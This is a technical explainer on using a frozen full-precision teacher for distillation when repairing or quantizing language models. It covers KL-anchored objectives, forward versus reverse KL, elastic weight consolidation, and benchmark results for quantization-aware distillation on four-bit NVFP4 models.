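# Distillation from a full-precision teacher as a way to preserve a model's abilities during weight repair

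## How a frozen original model constrains a repaired one

Distillation trains one neural network, the student, to match the output probabilities of another, the teacher. Engineers first used it to transfer a large network's abilities to a small one. Developers now also use it to preserve a model's abilities while changing its weights. When repairing damage to a language model or training out an unwanted behaviour, they can keep a frozen copy of the original as the teacher and penalise the altered model when its outputs differ from the copy's.

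The frozen original is the full-precision teacher. It keeps its weights in 16-bit or 32-bit numbers, whatever precision the student uses. A repair is any change to trained weights meant to undo damage or remove an unwanted behaviour. In such a repair, the training loss, which training minimizes, usually has two parts. The repair loss measures the problem being fixed, and the anchor term measures how far the student departs from the teacher. The anchor weight λ sets how much the anchor term counts.

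### Probabilities as training targets

A language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of one) that could come next in a text. Its last layer computes a raw score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into positive probabilities that sum to one, by dividing the exponential of each logit by the sum of the exponentials of all the logits. To write a passage, the model draws one token from this distribution, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

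Ordinary training compares the model's predicted probabilities with a hard target, which gives the token that actually came next in the training text a probability of 1 and every other token 0. A teacher instead supplies a soft target, its full probability distribution over the vocabulary. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, argued that much of a soft target's value lies in its small probabilities. An image classifier shown a BMW gives "garbage truck" a very small probability and "carrot" a far smaller one, and the ratio between the two carries information about how the network generalises. Since tiny probabilities barely affect the loss, they divided all the logits by a temperature above 1 before applying softmax, which flattens the distribution and gives unlikely answers more effect on the loss. At temperature 1, the student is trained to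 match the teacher's unmodified probabilities.

### Rounding and forgetting

One common source of damage is quantization, which stores a model's weights, and sometimes the intermediate values it computes, in fewer bits. A 16-bit code can represent 65,536 values but a 4-bit code only 16, so nearly every weight changes slightly, which introduces rounding error. Post-training quantization (PTQ) quantizes a finished model without training it further. *QDA* (2026), a paper on designing quantization recipes with AI agents, describes the usual procedure. It runs a small set of calibration texts through the network and quantizes one layer at a time, keeping each layer's output on those texts close to the original. GPTQ, for instance, rounds one column of weights at a time and adjusts the remaining columns to cancel the error.

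Benchmark scores can stay high even when a model's outputs have changed. In *Why Does Post-Training Quantization Work?*, Chen, Beyer and colleagues (2026) rounded the weights of the open-weight model Qwen3-32B to NVFP4, a 4-bit format from Nvidia. Average accuracy on six benchmarks fell by only 0.43 percentage points, but the model's most probable next token changed at 8 to 13 percent of positions, depending on the text. Smaller models tend to lose more accuracy. *Quantization-Aware Distillation for NVFP4 Inference Accuracy Recovery* (Xin, Priyadarshi and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways to recover lost accuracy through further training. Quantization-aware training (QAT) continues ordinary training while simulating the rounding. Quantization-aware distillation (QAD) also simulates the rounding but trains the student to match the full-precision teacher.

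Calibration text plays a larger role in repair by distillation, where training compares the teacher and student on it, than in PTQ, where it only guides the rounding. Even in PTQ, the choice of text matters. In *Preserving LLM Capabilities through Calibration Data Curation*, He, Yin and colleagues (2025) quantized an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model to four bits with GPTQ. Calibrating on mathematics questions instead of Wikipedia text raised the model's mathematics score from 31.2 to 36.9 but lowered its coding score from 34.8 to 32.2.

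Repair can itself damage a model through catastrophic forgetting, the loss of existing abilities when a network trains on something new. In *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016) explain that this happens because training on task B moves weights that mattered for task A. Interleaving examples of both tasks prevents it, but that requires the old training data, which the makers of language models rarely publish. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) define forgetting as a change in a model's outputs on earlier data. Under that definition, an obvious remedy is to penalise the change.

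### The anchored objective

In its general form the training loss is

total loss = repair loss + λ × KL(teacher ‖ student)

where KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. It is zero when they agree exactly and positive otherwise. The measure is lopsided, so it matters which distribution does the averaging:

forward KL = sum over tokens of teacher × ln(teacher ÷ student)

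reverse KL = sum over tokens of student × ln(student ÷ teacher)

The divergence is measured in nats when the logarithms are natural. Training computes the divergence at each token position in the calibration set and averages the results. The objective above uses the forward divergence; swapping the two names inside the brackets gives the reverse divergence.

For a vocabulary of three tokens, a teacher might assign probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and a student 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

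| Token | Teacher | Student | Part of forward KL | Part of reverse KL | Forward gradient | Reverse gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.2355 | −0.1682 | −0.200 | −0.214 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.3 | −0.0811 | 0.1216 | 0.100 | 0.094 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.0693 | 0.1386 | 0.100 | 0.120 |
| Sum | 1 | 1 | 0.0851 | 0.0920 | 0 | 0 |

The forward divergence is about 0.085 nats and the reverse about 0.092. Divergences of this size are realistic. After rounding Qwen3-32B, Chen and colleagues measured average forward divergences of 0.045 nats on web text, 0.079 on school mathematics problems and 0.090 on Wikipedia text.

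The last two columns give the gradient of each divergence with respect to the student's logits, and training moves each logit against its gradient. For forward KL, the gradient is the student's probability minus the teacher's. Token A's logit rises because the student gives A less probability than the teacher does, and the other two logits fall by equal amounts. For reverse KL, the gradient is the student's probability times the difference between ln(student ÷ teacher) and the divergence itself. Reverse KL lowers C's logit more than B's because the student's probability is twice the teacher's for C but only 1.5 times the teacher's for B.

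Forward and reverse KL give very different gradients when the student and teacher disagree more strongly. Suppose the student gives almost no probability to a token to which the teacher gives 0.2. The forward gradient on that token is still close to −0.2, so training restores it. The reverse gradient is close to zero because it is multiplied by the student's probability, so the token may never come back. If the student instead gives high probability to a token that is nearly impossible under the teacher, the forward gradient can never exceed 1, while the reverse gradient grows without limit as the teacher's probability shrinks. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar, 2026) gives both formulas and the usual names for these behaviours. Forward KL is called mode-covering because it makes the student cover everything that is likely under the teacher, and reverse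 KL is called mode-seeking because it lets the student cover only part of the teacher's distribution.

They then tested the difference by distilling 8-billion-parameter Llama models into 1-billion-parameter students on medical, scientific and arithmetic reasoning. Students trained with forward KL averaged 71 to 73 percent accuracy under every setting in the main comparison. Those trained with reverse KL averaged 35 to 72 percent, and did better when trained on text they had generated themselves (on-policy text) than on the teacher's. These students were learning new skills from a stronger model, so the accuracy figures may not carry over to repair, but the gradients do because they depend only on the teacher's and student's distributions.

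### What the anchor protects

An anchor term contains no information about which of the teacher's habits are worth keeping. A short calculation shows what this costs.

Suppose that on one prompt in the calibration set the teacher shows an unwanted behaviour with probability p, and the student shows it with probability q. The repair loss is −ln(1 − q), which is zero when the behaviour has gone and grows without limit as q approaches 1. With forward KL the total loss on this prompt is

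−ln(1 − q) + λ [ p ln(p ÷ q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p) ÷ (1 − q)) ]

Setting the derivative with respect to q to zero gives

1 ÷ (1 − q) + λ(1 − p) ÷ (1 − q) − λp ÷ q = 0

Multiplying through by q(1 − q) and cancelling leaves q(1 + λ) = λp, so the best the student can do is

q = λp ÷ (1 + λ)

The student misbehaves at λ ÷ (1 + λ) times the teacher's rate, however bad or rare the behaviour is. If the teacher misbehaves nine times in ten (p = 0.9), the student's rate is about 0.08 when λ is 0.1, 0.45 when λ is 1 and 0.82 when λ is 10. Reducing the rate from 0.9 to 0.01 would require a λ of about 0.011, and a weight that small does little to preserve useful behaviour on the same prompt.

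*Self-Knowledge Distillation with Progressive Refinement of Targets* (2020) shows that, at temperature 1, adding a teacher's soft target to an ordinary hard target amounts to training on a blend of the two. Here the hard target gives the unwanted behaviour probability 0 and the teacher gives it p. With weights 1 and λ, their average is λp ÷ (1 + λ), so a student that matches the combined target still produces the unwanted behaviour with that probability.

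The formula also holds when there are more than two possible outputs. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) splits the forward divergence over complete responses into three parts, which measure differences in the total probability of correct responses, in how that probability is divided among them, and in how the remaining probability is divided among incorrect responses. The same split applies here if "correct" is replaced with "wanted". The student can match the teacher perfectly within each group without weakening the repair, but the conflict over the total probability of wanted responses remains.

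Reverse KL changes the numbers, and at small λ it changes them a great deal. With the same repair loss and p = 0.9, the best values of q are:

| λ | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.0004 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.52 |
| 10 | 0.82 | 0.83 |

As q goes to zero, the forward divergence becomes infinite, so a forward anchor always preserves some of the behaviour. The reverse divergence at q = 0 is ln 10, about 2.3 nats, so a lightly weighted reverse anchor can't stop the repair from removing the behaviour completely. This favours reverse KL for removing a behaviour, but a reverse anchor gives the same weak protection to a useful ability that conflicts with the repair.

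The same conflict already arose in reinforcement learning on language models, which often includes a KL penalty toward a reference model. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* proves that when training directly rewards the probability of a correct answer and the reference model is ever wrong, a KL penalty in either direction keeps even the best achievable policy from being fully correct. A heavier penalty brings that policy's error rate closer to the reference model's. The paper proposes keeping only the part of the divergence that concerns correct responses. In one test, Qwen3-1.7B was trained on mathematics and then on chat. On a scale where 0 is the forgetting under unpenalised training and 100 is no forgetting, the narrower penalty scored 75.1 on mathematics and the full forward penalty scored 72.9. The narrower penalty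 also gave a slightly higher chat score. The gain is modest and depends on a checker that can mark each response as right or wrong, which is available for mathematics but not for many unwanted behaviours.

The calculation assumes that the repair loss and the anchor term apply to the same prompt, which can overstate the conflict between them. If the calibration set contains no prompt on which the teacher misbehaves, the two terms don't conflict on any prompt, and λ can be large. They still compete indirectly, because the same weights produce the outputs on every prompt.

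### Anchoring outputs or anchoring weights

Hinton and colleagues had already compressed models by training students on a weighted sum of two losses, one for the teacher's soft targets and one, with a smaller weight, for the correct labels. *Learning without Forgetting* (Li and Hoiem, 2016) used the same sum to teach an image classifier a new task without losing the old one, and without access to its original training images. Before training, Li and Hoiem ran the new task's images through the original network and recorded its outputs for the old task. They then trained the network to predict the new labels while still reproducing the recorded outputs, and weighted the two losses equally in most experiments.

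The method preserved more of the network's original accuracy when the new images resembled the old ones. The original network recognised about 57 percent of test images from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in a thousand categories. Plain fine-tuning on bird species cut that to 50.9 percent. Training with the recorded answers kept it at 54.7 percent, close to the 55.3 percent from training on old and new images together. When the new task was reading handwritten digits, ImageNet accuracy fell to 47.0 percent with plain fine-tuning and 49.8 percent with the recorded answers, compared with 57.0 percent for joint training. Li and Hoiem had expected the method to do poorly on digits, because a handwritten digit elicits very little of what a network has learned about photographs.

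A few months later Kirkpatrick and colleagues, at the AI company DeepMind, published an alternative that anchors the weights instead of the outputs. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) ties each weight to its old value with a penalty that works like a spring:

total loss = loss on the new task + sum over weights of (λ ÷ 2) × F × (weight − old weight)²

The stiffness F is the weight's Fisher information, an estimate of how strongly the network's outputs on the old task respond to that weight. On a series of digit-reading tasks, each with the pixels shuffled differently, springs of equal stiffness reduced the forgetting but left the network unable to learn the next task properly. When each spring's stiffness was set by its weight's importance, the network learned the new tasks and kept the old ones.

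EWC approximates the KL anchor when the weights change only slightly. The forward divergence is then about half the squared change in the weights, weighted by the full Fisher matrix, and EWC keeps only that matrix's diagonal. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) mention this interpretation in passing in *RL's Razor*, which mainly argues that divergence in outputs predicts forgetting better than movement in weights does. EWC needs the old data only once, to estimate the diagonal, and then needs neither old text nor a teacher in memory. However, the approximation gets worse as the weights move further.

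Experiments haven't settled whether it is better to anchor a model's outputs or its weights. Li and Hoiem compared their output anchor with a uniform penalty on weight changes and preferred the output anchor, because many small weight changes can add up to a large change in the network's outputs. Scholz, Thulke and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning LLMs for Translation*, found the opposite on a 1-billion-parameter Llama model that they trained to translate Amharic. Its average on general benchmarks fell from 44.9 to 38.6 under plain fine-tuning, compared with 39.7 for the best setting with a KL anchor and 42.4 for the best with EWC. But the two methods used different text. EWC used 75,000 general instruction examples to estimate how strongly to penalize changes to each weight, while the KL anchor compared student and teacher only on translation data and so, as Scholz and colleagues note,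 placed no constraint on other prompts. Their result is probably better evidence that the choice of text matters than that anchoring weights works better than anchoring outputs.

### Which teacher, which inputs, what weight

Anyone who anchors a repair has to choose a teacher, a calibration set and a value of λ.

The choice of teacher depends on what the repair is for. When the damage is rounding error, the original model can be the sole target of recovery, because a student that copied it perfectly would be fully repaired. QAD works this way, so it has no separate repair loss for the anchor to conflict with. When the original itself has the fault, it can only constrain some other objective, and the formula q = λp ÷ (1 + λ) applies wherever both act on the same prompt. A third option is to repair one model by other means, freeze it, and have the student copy it instead of the original, but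 the student may then pick up much besides the repair. Piskorz and colleagues built their experiments on this pattern, with a separate teacher trained for each task. In a side experiment, they instructed the teacher to reason in Spanish, and nearly all the students' responses were also in Spanish, except when training combined reverse KL with text generated by the student.

Early evidence suggests that training a student to match its teacher on some inputs can carry over to others, unless the selection is too narrow. Hinton and colleagues removed every example of the digit 3 from the images used to train a student to match its teacher. The student still recognised 98.6 percent of the 3s in the test set, once they had corrected a single number that made it answer "3" too rarely. When they used only 7s and 8s, the student got 13.2 percent of the whole test set wrong, even after a similar correction.

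Language models show a similar pattern. Marek and colleagues applied a forward KL anchor to text like the model's original training data and found that it removed most of the forgetting. Text sampled from the frozen model worked just as well. When Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct was learning to write Verilog, a hardware language, they prompted the model with only the marker that opens a text, and it produced passages resembling its training corpus. Text from another model's corpus also worked under the KL anchor. Ordinary next-token training on that same text caused more forgetting than no protection, perhaps because hard targets push the model toward a new corpus, whereas the teacher's soft targets only train it to keep its original predictions. *Towards Continual Learning* (2026) instead tested a reverse KL anchor on the new task's responses, using Qwen3-8B with λ between 0.001 and 0.1. Weak anchoring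 barely changed forgetting, and stronger anchoring could slow the new learning without restoring the old abilities.

A value of λ means little outside the setup it was used in. Marek and colleagues used 10 in several experiments, while the best value for Scholz and colleagues on Amharic was 0.0025, four thousand times smaller. Both values are reasonable, because a penalty on unrelated text can be heavy when it seldom opposes the new objective directly, whereas a penalty on the tokens the student is supposed to change opposes that objective at every step. The scale of the repair loss and the direction of the divergence also matter. Plotting the success of the repair against retained ability over a range of λ values is more useful than reporting λ alone.

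That curve can have a limit that no choice of λ removes. Marek and colleagues pretrained small language models, then fine-tuned them on Spanish with a KL anchor on text the models had generated. A model that had seen 20 training tokens per parameter improved its Spanish without losing any English. A 6-million-parameter model that had seen 17,000 tokens per parameter had almost no spare capacity left, so it lost English as it gained Spanish, and λ only determined how much English it lost for each gain.

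## Recovering four-bit models by matching the original

Quantization-aware distillation (QAD) trains the student only to minimise its divergence from the original model, with no repair loss and no λ. In January 2026, Xin and colleagues at Nvidia reported testing the method on five models stored in NVFP4, Nvidia's four-bit format.

Earlier work had combined distillation with simulated rounding. *LLM-QAT* (2023) trained quantized language models on text the models had generated themselves, to avoid the damage a narrow dataset could do to their general abilities, since the original training data is hard to reproduce. Generated text worked better than subsets of the original pre-training data. *BitDistiller* (2024) went below four bits and blended forward and reverse KL. Xin and colleagues used only forward KL, and most of their models had gone through several stages of post-training.

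### Codes, blocks and scales

A four-bit code in NVFP4 represents 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 or 6, with a plus or minus sign. To cover the actual range of a model's weights, the format also stores multipliers. Each block of 16 weights shares an 8-bit scale, and each weight matrix has one 32-bit scale on top:

weight = matrix scale × block scale × code

The block scale costs half a bit per weight, which brings the total to about 4.5 bits.

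The simplest rule for choosing a block scale maps the largest value in the block to 6. In a guide to quantizing its Nemotron 3 Ultra model, Nvidia gives the example of a block containing 10, 20, 30 and 40. Under this rule the scale would be 40 ÷ 6, or 6.67, but the nearest 8-bit scale is 6.5. Dividing by 6.5 gives 1.54, 3.08, 4.62 and 6.15, which round to 1.5, 3, 4 and 6. Multiplying these by 6.5 gives 9.75, 19.5, 26 and 39. The 30 has shrunk by 13 percent because the format has no value between 4 and 6. A scale of 10 would have stored all four numbers exactly. Better scales reduce the error, but 16 arbitrary weights seldom fit the available values this well.

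Nvidia's newest chips reach their highest speed only when both the weights and the activations (the intermediate values that the weights multiply) are in four bits. Both inputs to each multiplication then carry rounding error.

### Training through rounding

Gradient descent updates each weight according to how the loss changes when that weight changes slightly, and rounding destroys that information. With a scale of 1, moving a weight from 2.30 to 2.31 leaves its rounded value at 2, so the slope is zero. The rounded value stays at 2 until the weight reaches 2.5, where it jumps to 3.

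The usual workaround is the straight-through estimator. Training keeps a high-precision copy of every weight. The forward pass rounds these copies and computes the student's outputs from the rounded values. The backward pass treats rounding as the identity function and applies the gradient for each rounded weight to its high-precision copy. If a copy is at 2.48 and a larger weight would lower the loss, the first few updates don't change the rounded weight, but once the copy passes 2.5, the code switches from 2 to 3. The finished model keeps only the codes and scales.

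The estimator leaves the rounding error of the forward pass in the gradient. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *QATFactory*, an open-source framework for this kind of training, write the gradient on a weight matrix as

gradient on weights ≈ gradient on outputs × (activations + rounding error)ᵀ

Training without rounding the activations gave their NVFP4 students equal or better average scores, even though the deployed models did round activations. With MXFP4, a coarser format whose blocks hold 32 values, rounding the activations during training raised the average score of the 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 from 57.8 to 66.0. They tentatively suggest that NVFP4's smaller blocks leave little activation error for the student to adapt to, so simulating that error mostly adds noise.

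In QAD, the student starts as a quantized copy of the teacher. At each step, both models process the same batch of text and compute a probability distribution for the next token at every position. The only loss is the forward KL divergence between the two distributions, at temperature 1, averaged over positions. Its gradient updates the student's high-precision weights, while the teacher stays frozen. The text provides only context, because the loss does not use the actual next token as a target. Quantization-aware training (QAT) instead uses the ordinary cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the student assigned to the actual next token.

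Since no repair loss opposes the teacher, good results with QAD are not evidence that an anchored repair can remove a behaviour cheaply.

### How equal task loss can hide a changed model

Xin and colleagues compared the two methods on Llama Nemotron Super, a 49-billion-parameter reasoning model. They trained on about 0.3 billion tokens from the example responses used to fine-tune the original model, and tested on 5,000 held-out samples. QAT fully restored the original model's task loss, a cross-entropy of 0.408, while QAD finished slightly worse, at 0.416. But the QAT model diverged from the original by 0.311 nats, compared with 0.004 for QAD.

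At any one position, cross-entropy depends only on the probability the model gives the token that comes next. Suppose the teacher gives three tokens probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the first one comes next. A student that gives them 0.7, 0.01 and 0.29 has the same cross-entropy as the teacher, about 0.36 nats, but the forward KL divergence from teacher to student is 0.49 nats.

On text sampled from the teacher, such changes would show up over many positions, because the other tokens sometimes come next too. The average cross-entropy would then be

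cross-entropy = teacher's entropy + KL(teacher ‖ student)

and QAT's 0.311 nats would appear in full as extra loss. They don't appear on the fine-tuning dataset, which implies that the dataset isn't a representative sample of the teacher's own writing. Two models can fit such a dataset equally well while being far from each other. Xin and colleagues describe QAT as, in effect, another stage of post-training.

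The divergence between teacher and student over a whole passage is the sum of the per-token divergences, averaged over passages the teacher writes. If the measured averages held on such passages, 100 tokens would add up to 31 nats under QAT and 0.4 under QAD. Measured by average log probability, the QAT student would be about 30 trillion times less likely than the teacher to write such a 100-token passage, and the QAD student 1.5 times less likely.

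Reasoning models often write thousands of tokens before answering. The chance that the exact wording changes greatly overstates the loss of accuracy, because many wordings lead to the same answer. The more practical danger is that one changed token introduces a mistake and the model bases the rest of its reasoning on it. *ReSET* (2026), a paper on NVFP4 reasoning models, also identifies the build-up of errors over long reasoning as a reason four-bit formats are hard to use for these models.

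### Results on reasoning benchmarks

Xin and colleagues tested the models on competition mathematics (the 2024 and 2025 AIME exams), graduate-level science questions (GPQA-Diamond) and programming (LiveCodeBench and SciCode), among other benchmarks. They averaged the results over many attempts at each problem. The first three models in the table made 48 attempts per AIME problem and 20 per GPQA question, while Nemotron 3 Nano made 16 per AIME problem and 8 per GPQA question.

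| Model | Benchmark | 16-bit original | PTQ | QAT | QAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Nemotron Super, 49B | AIME25 | 46.0 | 32.3 | 41.5 | 45.6 |
| | GPQA-Diamond | 66.5 | 62.1 | 63.3 | 64.5 |
| Nemotron Nano V2, 9B | AIME25 | 71.1 | 69.8 | 67.1 | 71.5 |
| | GPQA-Diamond | 64.0 | 59.0 | 56.9 | 62.7 |
| AceReason Nemotron 1.1, 7B | AIME25 | 63.5 | 58.7 | 46.1 | 62.0 |
| | LiveCodeBench | 54.3 | 52.0 | 45.9 | 53.3 |
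| Nemotron 3 Nano, 30B | GPQA-Diamond | 73.0 | 71.6 | 66.0 | 72.7 |
| | SciCode | 33.0 | 30.5 | 25.8 | 32.3 |

QAD recovered more than half of the lost accuracy in every row and nearly all of it in some. QAT helped Llama Nemotron Super but left the other three models less accurate than post-training quantization (PTQ) alone did.

The smaller differences may be noise. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the 7-billion-parameter model in the table, reports that the model's AIME24 average has a standard deviation of 1.2 points with 32 attempts per problem and 0.7 with 64. A 1.5-point gap between QAD and the original is therefore hard to distinguish from zero, but the 16-point gap between QAD and QAT on AIME25 is far larger than this variation.

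### Why QAT damaged models trained by reinforcement learning

Liu and colleagues first fine-tuned AceReason on mathematics and programming answers written by DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model. Then they used reinforcement learning, in which the model wrote its own solutions and an automatic checker rewarded the correct ones. They included no KL penalty, so nothing in the loss tied the model to its earlier behaviour. Reinforcement learning raised the model's AIME25 score from 48.4 to 64.8.

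A reinforcement learning dataset of this kind contains problems but no worked solutions, so Xin and colleagues used the responses from the first phase for both QAT and QAD. On average over this text, QAT's gradient on a token's logit is the student's probability for the token minus how often the token actually follows. This pulls the student toward imitating those fine-tuning responses, which is roughly what the model did before reinforcement learning. QAD's gradient on the same text is the student's probability minus the teacher's, so it pulls the student toward a model that has already been through reinforcement learning.

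The scores fit this explanation closely. Before reinforcement learning, Liu and colleagues measured 62.0 on AIME24, 48.4 on AIME25 and 43.8 on LiveCodeBench. After QAT on the finished model, Xin and colleagues measured 62.1, 46.1 and 45.9 on the same tests. QAT seems to have undone most of what reinforcement learning had added. However, neither paper makes this comparison, and two models with equal scores can still behave differently.

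Reinforcement learning can't be the whole explanation, because QAT also harmed Nemotron Nano V2, which Xin and colleagues class as shaped mainly by fine-tuning on example responses. Including text from after reinforcement learning wasn't enough to prevent the harm either. For Nemotron 3 Nano, they mixed fine-tuning data with responses generated from reinforcement learning prompts, and QAT still scored below PTQ.

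Independent experiments at three bits also favor distillation. Lv, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Low-Bit Quantization-Aware Training Work for Reasoning LLMs?*, trained two rounded models on mathematics solutions and averaged their scores on three mathematics benchmarks. A 1.5-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1's answers scored 10.5 points below the unrounded original after cross-entropy training and 8.1 points below after distillation. For Qwen3-4B, which they class as trained by reinforcement learning, the gaps were 21.4 and 9.3 points. The two models also differ in size and family, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

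The starting point also mattered. Those students began from simple rounding, which had cut Qwen3-4B's average from 82.9 to 0.8. GPTQ, which adjusts weights as it rounds them, reached about 72 on the same benchmarks without training, well above the 61.5 from cross-entropy training and slightly below the 73.6 from distillation. When Lv and colleagues started the smaller model from GPTQ, cross-entropy training brought it to 55.3 and distillation to 56.5, so a good starting point removed much of distillation's advantage. Their reproduction of BitDistiller on that model scored 57.1.

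Developers who still have their reinforcement learning setup can include the rounding in training. Xu and colleagues did this when training the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model on mathematics, and it reached an average of 50.8 in NVFP4. Ordinary reinforcement learning reached 52.1, but rounding the model afterwards cut that to 48.1. This doesn't work on a badly damaged model, which gets too few answers right to earn rewards. When Lv and colleagues applied reinforcement learning directly to their 1.5-billion-parameter model after simple rounding, its average rose only from 10.4 to 10.8. When they used distillation first, the average reached 56.8.

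### What the text has to contain

Xin and colleagues varied QAD's training text on AceReason.

| Text used for QAD | AIME24 | AIME25 | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (PTQ only) | 69.4 | 58.7 | 52.0 |
| Fine-tuning data, mathematics and code | 71.7 | 62.0 | 53.3 |
| Mathematics only | 71.0 | 61.7 | 53.1 |
| Code only | 71.0 | 62.0 | 53.3 |
| Teacher's answers to reinforcement learning problems | 71.9 | 61.3 | 52.6 |
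| The same, correct answers only | 70.5 | 61.6 | 52.3 |
| Teacher's text generated from a start marker alone | 70.1 | 60.9 | 52.4 |
| Random tokens | 68.6 | 60.0 | 51.7 |

Training on code alone gave almost the same mathematics scores as training on both subjects. Xin and colleagues attribute this to knowledge of other domains contained in the teacher's probabilities. A simpler explanation may be that the same rounded weights produce both kinds of answer, so correcting their errors on code also corrects many of their errors on mathematics. AceReason's code and mathematics answers are also both long chains of reasoning, so transfer between them is easier than transfer to, say, casual conversation. Xu and colleagues found a similar effect in the 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5, where students trained on code scored at least as well on AIME25 as students trained on mathematics in three of four matched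 comparisons.

Keeping wrong answers in the training data did no clear harm. Scores were higher on two of the three benchmarks and slightly lower on AIME25, but most of these differences are within the noise. QAD trains the student to predict what the teacher would predict next in a given context, and an incorrect solution still provides contexts for this.

Training with QAD on random tokens gave an average of 60.1 over the three benchmarks, practically the same as the 60.0 without training. It didn't damage the model because QAD only trained it to respond to the random tokens as the original does. Cross-entropy training would have taught it to write nonsense.

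Some changes of training text reduced accuracy. On Nemotron 3 Nano, training only on responses generated from reinforcement learning prompts gave an AIME25 score of 82.7, below the 85.0 from PTQ, but also the best GPQA-Diamond and SciCode scores. In the three-bit experiments by Lv and colleagues, distilling on Wikipedia text after calibrating GPTQ on mathematics caused mathematics accuracy to drop sharply, and it never returned to its starting level. Coarser rounding probably makes the choice of text matter more.

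### Loss, learning rate and teacher

Replacing KL with the squared error between the two models' logits gave equal or lower scores on every benchmark. For AceReason, the AIME24 score stayed at 71.7, while AIME25 fell from 62.0 to 60.1 and LiveCodeBench from 53.3 to 52.4. KL mainly penalises errors on tokens that either model might generate, whereas squared error penalises logit errors equally across the whole vocabulary, nearly all of which is practically impossible at most positions.

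Without a λ to tune, the learning rate needs the most care, because training steps that are too large can harm a model even when the target is correct. AceReason scored between 60.9 and 62.0 on AIME25 at rates from 0.000001 to 0.0001. Nemotron Nano V2 scored 71.5 at the lowest of these rates and 65.2 at the highest, below the 69.8 it scored before any training. The drop was larger for a 12-billion-parameter vision-language model, which scored 47.6 on questions about infographics at the highest rate and 78.9 at a rate fifty times lower. Xin and colleagues suggest that models fine-tuned on example responses have already converged on that data, while reinforcement learning moves a model away from it and makes larger steps useful.

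A stronger teacher didn't help either. When the 12-billion-parameter Nemotron Nano V2 taught the 9-billion-parameter student, the student's score fell from 71.5 to 69.8 on AIME25 and from 67.8 to 66.7 on LiveCodeBench. The student had to undo its rounding damage and also learn to match a different model's outputs, which Xin and colleagues think would take more data. The differences are small and come from one pair of models, but they favour the original as teacher when the goal is recovery.

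### Costs and remaining gaps

QAD rarely restored the original model's full performance. After QAD, Llama Nemotron Super scored 64.5 on GPQA-Diamond, compared with 66.5 for the original. Nemotron 3 Nano scored 68.9 on LiveCodeBench, the same as after PTQ, while the original scored 72.1.

Repair also gains little where PTQ does little damage. On the vision-language model, PTQ lowered scores by at most 1.1 points on five percentage-scored benchmarks, and QAT did about as well as QAD. Xin and colleagues attribute this to the small initial loss and the model's simple training history, a single stage of fine-tuning after pre-training. Very large models hardly need repair. The 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1, for example, scored 80.0 on AIME24 both before and after PTQ.

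Nvidia later saw the same pattern on Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, a 30-billion-parameter model. On an aggressively quantized early version, PTQ kept a median of 96.3 percent of the original's scores, and QAD raised that to 99.7 percent. The released version used gentler quantization, and QAD's median was 99.0 percent, slightly below PTQ's 99.2 percent. QAD raised scores on several agentic and coding benchmarks but lowered the score on a long-document benchmark from 50.0 to 48.5.

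The training is much shorter than the original post-training but still substantial. Xin and colleagues needed about 0.3 billion tokens for Llama Nemotron Super, 0.8 billion for AceReason, 2.5 billion for Nemotron 3 Nano and 6 billion for Nemotron Nano V2. The training also takes a lot of memory. For the 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5, Xu and colleagues measured 167 GiB of GPU memory in use, only 17 GiB of it for the frozen teacher. Training small add-on matrices instead of all the weights let the teacher and student share one copy of the weights, which cut the total to 57 GiB but lowered average accuracy by about one point.

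Xin and colleagues probably inflated their results a little by the way they chose their final models. From each run, they took the ten checkpoints with the lowest validation loss and kept the one with the best average score on the evaluation benchmarks. If ten equally good checkpoints had scores with a standard deviation of one point, the best would appear about 1.5 points better than it really was. Averaging over several benchmarks reduces this effect, and the effect can't explain QAD's large lead over QAT. But it could account for part of the last point or two of recovery, since the original model wasn't selected this way.

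Recovery can also be much weaker outside the training data than a divergence of 0.004 suggests. Xin and colleagues don't report the divergence after PTQ, so that figure doesn't show how much of the damage QAD removed. Xu and colleagues measured Qwen3.5's divergence on chat, web and Wikipedia text before and after QAD. Simple rounding left an average divergence of 0.078 nats, and QAD lowered it only to 0.068. Although most of the divergence remained, the student's score on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, rose from 63.7 to 83.0, slightly above the original's 82.3.

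Matching outputs also leaves the model's internal computation free to change. *Beyond Output Matching* (Tu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compares the activations of teacher and student with a similarity score that equals 1 when both models arrange a set of tokens in the same pattern. In the last layer of Nemotron 3 Nano, the similarity was 0.983 after PTQ but 0.740 after QAD. Adding a loss term that preserves the pattern raised the similarity to 0.985 and the LiveCodeBench score from 68.9 to 70.3. On the smaller Qwen3-4B-Thinking, QAD recovered only a third of the AIME25 accuracy lost to rounding, and the extra term raised the score from 68.5 to 72.3. Similarity alone doesn't make a model accurate, since PTQ kept it high and had the lowest scores. But the improvements suggest that output matching on a limited set of texts doesn't preserve some useful internal structure.

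Xin and colleagues tested mathematics, programming, science, instruction following, long documents and images, but not safety, such as whether a model still refuses harmful requests. A low average divergence on reasoning text can't show whether it does, because such text contains few harmful requests. A model that matched its teacher exactly would also be only as safe as the teacher.

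## Choosing the teacher and the text when repairing damaged weights

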